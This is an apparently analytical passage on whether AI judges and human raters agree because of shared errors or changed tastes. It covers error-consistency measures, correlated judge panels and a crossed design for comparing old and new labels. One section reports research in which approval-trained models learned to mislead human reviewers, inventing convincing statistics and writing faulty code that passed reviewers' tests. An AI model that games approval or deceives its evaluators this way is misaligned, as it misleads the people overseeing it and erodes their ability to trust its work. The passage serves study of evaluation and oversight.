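The low agreement among general readers may reflect varied tastes, as the researchers expected. If years of reading the same few models made those tastes more alike, human–human agreement would rise and the labels would look more reliable. An AI judge with the same taste would also agree with more of the labels. Readers who enjoy the models' style would see little wrong with this, but those who value a range of styles, including ones that few people like at first, would see the higher agreement rate as evidence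 of a loss.

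## Agreement that comes from shared errors

An AI judge and a human rater can agree more often just because they make more of the same mistakes, even if neither learned them from the other. If both take confident wording as a sign of accuracy, both will prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the item will count as agreement.

### How overlapping errors change the rate

Suppose a judge is wrong on a share e₁ of two-way choices, a rater is wrong on a share e₂, and both are wrong on a share s. With only two options, two wrong verdicts are always the same verdict, so the judge and the rater disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong:

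agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2s

The table shows this for two raters, human or AI, who are each right 80% of the time. The kappa values are for the case where both verdicts are equally common.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Independent | 4% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Half of each rater's errors shared | 10% | 80% | 0.60 |
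| Identical | 20% | 100% | 1.00 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. Kappa doesn't help, because it removes only the agreement that follows from how often each verdict occurs.

A rise in agreement from 68% to 82% has at least two explanations. The AI judge and the human rater may both have improved from 80% to 90% correct, with their errors still independent. Or both may have stayed at 80%, while the share of items that both get wrong grew from 4% to 11%.

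*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes error consistency, a measure that separates agreement due to shared errors from agreement due to accuracy. It has the same form as kappa, but its baseline is the agreement expected from two independent raters with the same accuracies. If both raters are 80% accurate, the baseline is 68%, and agreement of 82% gives a score of (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.44. If both are 90% accurate, agreement of 82% equals the baseline, so the score is zero. The calculation requires knowing how often each rater is right, which nobody knows for most of the answers that AI judges compare.

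### Preferences that people and simulated users share

Kirk and colleagues compared people's preferences with a model's imitation of them. GPT-4o role-played each returning participant, using the person's demographics and written statements about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

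| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Picked the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 68.8% |

Picking at random would find the favourite 25% of the time. The 68.8% figure compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session, so it probably overstates how consistent they would be a week later. GPT-4o still fell far short of that figure. The correlations look much better, but they cover only four models, and the version with a correlation of 0.99 put the top two in the wrong order.

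The simulated users that held their own conversations also shared some human biases. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a model came first by about 15%. Among people, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale raised those odds by 18%. Neither effect differed significantly between people and simulated users.

A shared preference for longer answers could explain much of the agreement between AI judges and human raters about the ranking. Opening answers averaged 355 characters for the two models trained on people's ratings, 306 for the untrained model and 262 for the model that received a description of the user. People ranked the models in the same order, so counting characters alone would have come close to their ranking. Length wasn't the only reason for people's choices, and a preference for it is easier to defend than a preference for sycophancy, because a longer answer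 may be more useful.

Comparing a judge with people exposes the biases that people lack. When GPT-4o read the four conversations, it ranked the first one best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. When it held its own conversations, those figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. People ranked each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. A developer who improved this judge by studying its disagreements with people would probably fix its position bias but not its preference for flattery, which people share.

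### Answers that mislead people

A judge and a rater can come to share more errors even if neither changes, because the answers they judge can change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training for human approval changes a model's answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. Reviewers then checked answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The reviewers earned more for correct decisions.

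| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct after training. Reviewers tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests for them. On reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first one.

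When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers became more correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from the reward, not the training method.

The same change in answers could raise an AI judge's agreement with people. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers as often as the reviewers did in the second row of the table, and its errors are independent of theirs. On wrong answers, the judge and a reviewer would agree 50% of the time before training and 58% after it. If the same invented statistics fooled both, agreement would rise further. Wen and colleagues did not test an AI judge this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

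Their programming experiment includes a simple automatic judge, which approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with the reviewers' at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between reviewers. Actual correctness, defined by a much larger set of tests, correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49. Anyone choosing a judge by its agreement with people would have picked the two easy tests over the full set.

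These models were small and the reviewers had little time, though visitors to Chatbot Arena often spend less. In the 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, training on people's ratings made answers more sycophantic, but also more specific, meaning more concrete and tailored. Specificity had the larger effect on ratings. Training on approval can therefore make answers more useful as well as more flattering. The study had no answer key, so it can't show whether people also accepted more mistakes.

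Newer judges might be misled by wrong answers less often than people are, given how much more often they pick the correct answer on JudgeBench. If so, their agreement with hurried raters would fall, because they would reject wrong answers that the raters accepted.

### Errors that models share

Asking more AI judges is a common way to check a verdict. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives the example of ten judges deciding whether a passage is relevant to a question, with eight calling it relevant. Their agreement is strong evidence if the eight reached their verdicts independently, but much weaker if they have similar training or the same prompt.

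*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on this. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of n judges carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a ρ of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those 51 items may be mislabeled, which would make correct judges look wrong. But half of the errors on these items were verdicts of "contradiction", the right label for only 16.5% of the full set, so the judges probably shared a tendency to overuse it.

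Models can also choose the same wrong answer when several are available. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it.

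Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern for more accurate models. Because these models make fewer mistakes, the total number of shared mistakes can still fall, but the mistakes that remain are the ones a second model is least likely to catch.

Similarity between models also affects the scores they give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, other models' written answers to difficult exam questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version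 of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

High agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 82.0% of 150 comparisons of research ideas. Two people agreed on 44.0%, and a person and an AI judge on about 64%, with many of the disagreements involving ties. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed on about 99% of more than 400,000 decisions, and describes this as evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

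Researchers can discount votes that tend to move together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a method that estimates both the judges' reliability and their dependence on one another from their verdicts alone. Amazon Science reports its accuracy with ten judges:

| Task | Simple majority | Votes weighted by reliability | Votes also adjusted for dependence |
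|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The gains are large, but the method needs some disagreement to learn from. If all ten judges make the same mistake, it can't be detected from their verdicts alone. Human labels could help detect it, provided that people don't make the same mistake. *CARE*, which proposes another method for combining judges, lists verbosity and style among the causes of their shared errors. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so their labels are a poor check on errors caused by verbosity.

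### Tasks with a recorded outcome

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Im ran 2,160 conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini read each one twice and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

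The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the recorded outcome in only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations recorded as failures. Passing every conversation would have matched the record 53.4% of the time, and Im's counts imply a kappa of about 0.07. In one conversation that ended politely, the judge passed the agent even though it had cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy.

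The database record isn't a perfect standard either, so two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database and 55 that were fully correct. The table compares their labels with the database check and with judges that read the full conversations. The first column is weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

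| | Matched people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the company's policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Database check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

A stronger judge did better but still missed more than half of the forbidden changes. When given the policy document, it caught all of them but also rejected most of the good work.

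In this study, human labels exposed the judge's errors. The two people had the policy and a list of every change to the database, and they were looking for violations. A rater who only skimmed the conversation might have made the same error as the judge because of the polite ending. If a judge and a rater both passed every conversation, they would agree 100% of the time but match the recorded outcome only 53.4% of the time.

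People were less reliable on whether the agent had complied with the policy. The two labellers, Im and a colleague, at first agreed on 65% of conversations. They then met to settle on a common criterion and judged the conversations again, which raised agreement to 74%. But kappa was still only 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often and so would agree more often by chance.

### Matters of taste

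There is no factual record to check when deciding which of two travel posts about Hawaii is better. If most people enjoy the longer post, a judge that prefers it has arguably made no error, and a critic who calls the preference a shared error just has different taste.

Whether a cue such as length misleads a judge depends on what the labels are meant to record. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies and replies with links on the ChangeMyView forum were more likely to persuade both people and models. Those labels record persuasion, so length was a useful cue. If the labels were meant to record which argument was sound, relying on length would be a bias.

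Few comparisons are about enjoyment alone. The MT-Bench prompt includes accuracy and relevance among its criteria, along with creativity, and a charming travel post can still contain factual errors, such as the wrong island for a beach. Researchers can check such facts separately, even if the overall verdict is a matter of taste.

A single verdict is also an incomplete measure of what a person prefers. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72.3% of cases. Their stated favourite matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. This behaviour shows attention, which isn't the same as liking, but a judge that matches what people say they prefer may not match what they choose to use.

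Labels also have to vary with whatever the researcher wants to compare. In SummEval, the system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' labels therefore can't rank the systems, regardless of which group judges summaries better. Narayanan warns that labels can vary in this way and still measure the wrong thing.

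Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, use no human labels and instead test whether a judge's choices are consistent under rational choice theory. For example, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This can reveal an erratic judge even where there is no right answer, but not a steady bias, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass.

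## How to tell which side moved

Suppose an AI judge from 2023 agreed with the raters of 2023 on 80% of comparisons, and a judge from 2026 agrees with the raters of 2026 on 88%. The judges' preferences may have changed, the raters' may have, or both. Researchers can tell which by comparing both judges with both sets of labels on the same items.

### The crossed design

The table shows four ways agreement could rise from 80% to 88% on the same 100 two-way comparisons. It leaves out random inconsistency for now.

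| | Only the judge moved | Only people moved | Each moved toward the other | Both also changed in a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, old labels | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New judge, old labels | 88% | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| Old judge, new labels | 80% | 88% | 83% | 74% |
| New judge, new labels | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

If only the judge changed, the new judge agrees with 88% of the old labels, and the old judge agrees with 80% of the new ones. If only the human raters changed, these figures are reversed, and the old judge agrees with 88% of the new labels even though its verdicts are the same.

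In the third column, agreement rises five points when the new judge is compared with the old labels, and three points when the old judge is compared with the new labels. The change in the judge therefore accounts for five of the eight points, and the change in the human labels accounts for the other three. The two-sided model separates these changes, which a single agreement rate can't do.

The two gains don't always add up to eight. Suppose the old judge and the old raters both preferred the longer answer in ten comparisons, and the new judge and today's raters both prefer the shorter one. The new judge also adopts the old raters' verdict on four other items, and today's raters adopt the old judge's verdict on four more. The new judge then agrees with today's raters 88% of the time but with the old labels only 74% of the time, less than the old judge did. Testing it only on the old labels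 would make it look worse than the old judge. This could explain the low scores of some 2026 models on older software engineering labels, and relabeling the same code would test that.

### Comparing old labels with new ones

These four agreement rates can miss a change in how people label items. Suppose that, out of 100 items, people changed their labels to match the old judge's on ten and to differ from them on ten others. The old judge would still agree with 80% of the new labels. Comparing the old and new human labels directly would reveal the change, because they would match on only 80% of items.

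The fifth measurement needs a baseline, since people also contradict themselves within days. In the three-day repeat study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters made the same choice 68% of the time. If r is the share of choices that people repeat after a few days, and their usual preference has reversed on a share t of items over several years, then:

match after several years = (1 − t)r + t(1 − r) = r − t(2r − 1)

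Suppose the same raters return after three years and repeat 62% of their choices. Without a baseline, their taste would seem to have changed on 38% of items. With r = 0.68, the formula gives t = 0.06 / 0.36, or about 17%. But r has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so the 62% is also consistent with no lasting change.

The baseline also has to use the same kind of label. If different people supply the new labels, the baseline should be how often two people agree when they label in the same year. If each label combines several votes, the baseline should compare two such combined labels.

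Random inconsistency tends to go in both directions, so the direction of label changes is also informative. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators marked the examples they found annoying, with 80 repeats hidden among each annotator's items. On the repeats, one annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to show a trend. However, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another on a different day. A baseline from a single session would miss such a shift, which could then be mistaken for a change in taste over years.

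Some ratings hardly reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected in 2023. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, one participant rated the answer 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. If a dataset contains many such items, its old and new labels will often differ even if nobody's preferences have changed.

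### How many items it takes

To find out whether people moved, researchers would compare the old judge's agreement with the old labels to its agreement with the new ones. With two-way choices, only the items whose label changed can affect the difference. If d is the share of such items and δ is the shift in the agreement rate, the number of items needed is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. The table assumes single votes repeat 68% of the time. Labels that combine five such votes would repeat about 90% of the time.

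| Shift in the agreement rate | Items needed, one vote per label | Items needed, five votes per label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 450 | 210 |
| 4 points | 1,700 | 670 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 2,300 |

Combining several votes into each label reduces the number of items needed to detect a shift but hardly changes the number of votes. With five votes per label, detecting a four-point shift takes about 3,350 votes. Single votes are noisier, so the same change in people's preferences would move the agreement rate by only 2.7 points, and detecting that would take about 3,700 votes. Needing fewer items still matters because nobody can add more items to an old dataset.

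Liu and colleagues reached a similar figure for a related problem, calculating that 400 MT-Bench items were enough to detect an improvement of four to five points when they changed a judge's prompt. The formula gives the same number if the change affects whether the judge is right on about 11% of items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations that using 20% fewer items than recommended cut the chance of detecting a difference from about 80% to 70%.

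MT-Bench has about 1,900 comparisons without ties, most of them with a single vote. New votes on all of them could probably detect a four-point shift but not a two-point shift. The real sensitivity would be somewhat lower, because the comparisons come from 80 questions and six models and so are not independent.

Much smaller samples can settle simpler questions. Omar and colleagues tested whether judges could replace a human rater, and found that judges that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100. The underlying score kept changing as they added items, so a sample large enough for a pass-or-fail decision may be too small to measure a shift of a few points.

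### Safeguards

The crossed design attributes a change correctly only if the two rounds of labelling have no important differences other than their dates. New raters should get the same instructions as the original raters, including the rule on ties, and each new label should combine the same number of votes as the old one. Several problems remain even with these controls.

Different raters may have different tastes. A returning panel removes this problem by asking the original raters to label the original items again. Changing the raters can also change the scores when average tastes are stable. In a set of ratings of harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Replacing less consistent raters with more consistent ones could therefore look like a change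 in public opinion.

PRISM would be a good starting point for such a panel. It contains more than 68,000 ratings of answers from 21 models, and Kirk and colleagues brought some participants back to rate new answers. Those participants could also rerate the answers they saw the first time. But only about a third of the original group returned, and they may like AI more than those who didn't. The 2023 models also had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, so the old answers would be a poor test of whether people have come to like long, elaborately formatted ones.

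A returning panel can show that people changed, but not that AI changed them. The raters are also older by then and may have learned more about the subjects of the questions. If heavy AI users moved toward the judge and raters with little exposure to AI did not, AI is a more likely cause than something that affected everyone.

Raters who have never used a language model are becoming hard to find. Among the 530 returning participants, about 103 had never used one in 2023, and about 11 of them still hadn't in 2025. Eleven people could supply hundreds of votes, but their votes would be a poor guide to other people's preferences, since people who have avoided AI for so long are probably unusual in other ways. Recruiting offline might find more non-users, but they would differ from the original raters in age or education. Non-users also read news articles and emails that models helped write, so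 they have had some exposure to model writing.

Researchers can create a difference in exposure instead. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI daily about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. In the project's earlier experiments, sharing feelings with an AI just once made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The same approach could test whether a month of heavy use changes which of two answers people prefer. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people used the models more because they already liked their style. But most participants would already be AI users, so the experiment would measure only the effect of extra use, and their first few months of use may have had a larger effect.

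Supervision can prevent raters from copying a chatbot's verdict. Wang and colleagues prohibited their raters from using language models but encouraged them to use internet search, which now often shows AI-written answers. A supervised room or a locked-down browser would not depend on raters' honesty, as this rule does. However, supervision is expensive and may make people more careful than the unsupervised raters of 2023, which would change the labels. Statistical checks are cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues' method is reliable only against raters who copy or guess outright. None of these measures removes AI's effect on raters' own taste, which the new labels should record.

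The old judge has to stay the same as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* excluded 23 of the 129 model names in its data because they could refer to different models at different times. A fixed version can still behave differently if its developer changes the hidden instructions or settings, so the study also checked whether each model's answers had changed in length. That check is less useful for a judge, whose verdicts are short, so an archive should keep the prompt and settings along with the model. Saved verdicts are better than the model for items it has already judged, because they can't change. Researchers need the model only for items it hasn't judged, but its developer may have withdrawn it by then.

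A newer judge that memorised the old labels during training could appear to have moved toward human raters. Testing on unpublished items and labels rules this out. For a comparison with 2023, someone must have kept a set from that year private since then. Publishing the results is safe, but sending the items to a company's model could expose them, so a private set can become less reliable with each use.

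A judge and its raters can also both start making the same mistakes. Tasks with checkable outcomes, such as code that either runs or fails, would show whether both sides became more accurate. If agreement rises from 80% to 88% but accuracy doesn't rise, shared errors are a likely explanation. However, accuracy on code is a poor guide to preferences between two travel posts, where a change in taste would matter most.

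### What existing studies cover

Existing work covers two of the five measurements on MT-Bench:

| Measurement | Source |
|---|---|
| Old judge, old labels | Zheng and colleagues (GPT-4) |
| New judges, old labels | Norman and colleagues |
| Old judge, new labels | None |
| New judges, new labels | None on the same items |
| Old labels, new labels | None |

No study appears to have collected new human votes on MT-Bench or completed the crossed design for any set of AI answers. Several recent studies compare new judges with new labels, but they use new items, so their results can't fill the fourth row.

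Research on search engines comes closest. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) returned to a 2019 benchmark of 43 search queries, for which assessors had graded passages of text for relevance. Eight search researchers regraded a large sample of the passages, with two researchers assigned to each query. The team then scored older and newer search systems, including some based on GPT-4o, against both the original and the new grades. These systems resemble AI judges in that they decide which passages best answer a query.

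The systems' order stayed much the same, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, although most scores were lower with the new labels. Some newer systems changed places, and those that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly in rank. Parry and colleagues think they probably fell because GPT-4o is sensitive to the order in which it receives the passages, so the drop isn't clear evidence that GPT-4o had fitted the 2019 labels too closely.

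The study also includes the fifth measurement and a baseline for it. With relevance reduced to yes or no, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 between two new assessors and from 0.28 to 0.31 between a new assessor and the original one. People's idea of relevance may have changed since 2019, but differences in the assessors or the procedure could explain the gap on their own. The new assessors were academics working to a different procedure, and the original instructions left a lot open. For the query "dog day afternoon meaning", an assessor could look for the meaning of the phrase or for the film of that name.

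Parry and colleagues also used the new assessors' combined grades to rank the passages, as if the assessors were a search system, and scored that ranking against the 2019 labels. The ranking scored 0.81 out of 1, while leading systems score 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may have learned the quirks of the old labels. This can happen even if the system was never trained on the labels, because developers often train new systems on the output of older ones that scored well on the same benchmark. Some AI judges may have learned the quirks of GPT-4, the first successful judge on MT-Bench, in the same way.

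Two studies of synthetic speech have collected new ratings of old material. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) played samples from many past competitions to new listeners, partly to find out whether opinions change over time. Within each competition, the systems' new average scores correlated strongly with the originals. This suggests that the rankings are fairly stable, but averages can correlate strongly even if many individual ratings changed or listeners became stricter overall. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether listeners' ratings have changed since its release.

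*Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) collected new labels for two sets of paired spoken answers, with 497 and 314 items. The new raters judged content, voice quality and expression separately before giving an overall verdict, and could say whether tied answers were both good or both bad. The original labels recorded only a winner or, in one set, a plain tie. Because the old and new labels differ in method as well as date, comparing them can't show whether listeners' preferences changed.

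Researchers can look for changes in people's choices without repeating any items. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) trained one model to predict choices from the early years of a dataset and another from all years, then tested both on the later choices. The model trained on early years did worse on two of five tasks, which suggests that those choices had become harder to predict from earlier ones. This method needs only existing records, but the later choices concern different items, so a change in the options could produce the same result as a change in taste.

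*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses Chatbot Arena votes on the same models over time, but the answers vary and the public log contains no text, so the votes can't show whether people would judge the same answer differently today. For 18 frequently judged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, or 0.19 points after subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models. This suggests that researchers could measure and correct for such shifts by including the same reference items in every future round of labelling, without having to find the original raters.

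### Whether old labels are the right reference

Even a complete crossed design would not show which labels to trust, because people may have come to agree with the judge more by learning to notice flaws or by getting used to flattery. The 2023 labels record what certain people preferred at the time, after about a minute with two answers, and age alone doesn't make them a record of human values.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels aren't preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or formed opinions on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In their ratings of harmful requests, one person rated a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, but gave 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A change between old and new labels on such items might only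 mean that something else came to mind the second time.

They accept that many comparisons do reflect real preferences, particularly those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer. They suggest treating a preference as more meaningful if it survives a delay and a change of wording. This would help remove noise from both sets of labels, but a stable preference can still rest on a misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency while answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "supportive". If the common meaning of "helpful" has shifted since 2023, old and new labels will differ even where people still want the same things.

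A stronger test would let raters see the main faults of both answers, hear the best case for each and take as long as they liked before deciding again. A preference that lasts through this probably reflects their values better than a quick click does. However, somebody has to choose the arguments, and a fluent case can persuade people of something false. Balancing the two sides and varying their order would reduce this risk but not remove it. Raters' judgments after reflection also depend on their current tastes. Someone who has grown used to a model's style may sincerely endorse it after a long discussion, even though they might have rejected it just as sincerely in 2023.

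Later regret reflects information that nobody had at the time of rating. A user who followed a chatbot's travel advice learns whether the connection was too tight, and people who act on AI advice often revise their ratings. But regret depends on luck as well as the quality of the advice, since a storm can ruin a sensible plan. The user also never finds out how the rejected answer would have worked. And people rarely regret a completed change in taste. Readers who no longer enjoy unusual prose may not miss it, so a lack of regret is weak evidence that they lost nothing.

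Real outcomes depend less on anyone's opinion. Researchers could randomly give users one of two answers and record whether the program worked, the student passed the exam or the patient's blood pressure fell. If the new labels predicted these outcomes better than the old ones did, that would be good evidence that people had learned something. But outcomes take time to collect, and many ordinary requests have no measurable outcome. Someone also has to decide which outcome counts. One explanation may help a student pass the exam while another makes the student curious about the subject, and the exam result doesn't show which the student should want more.
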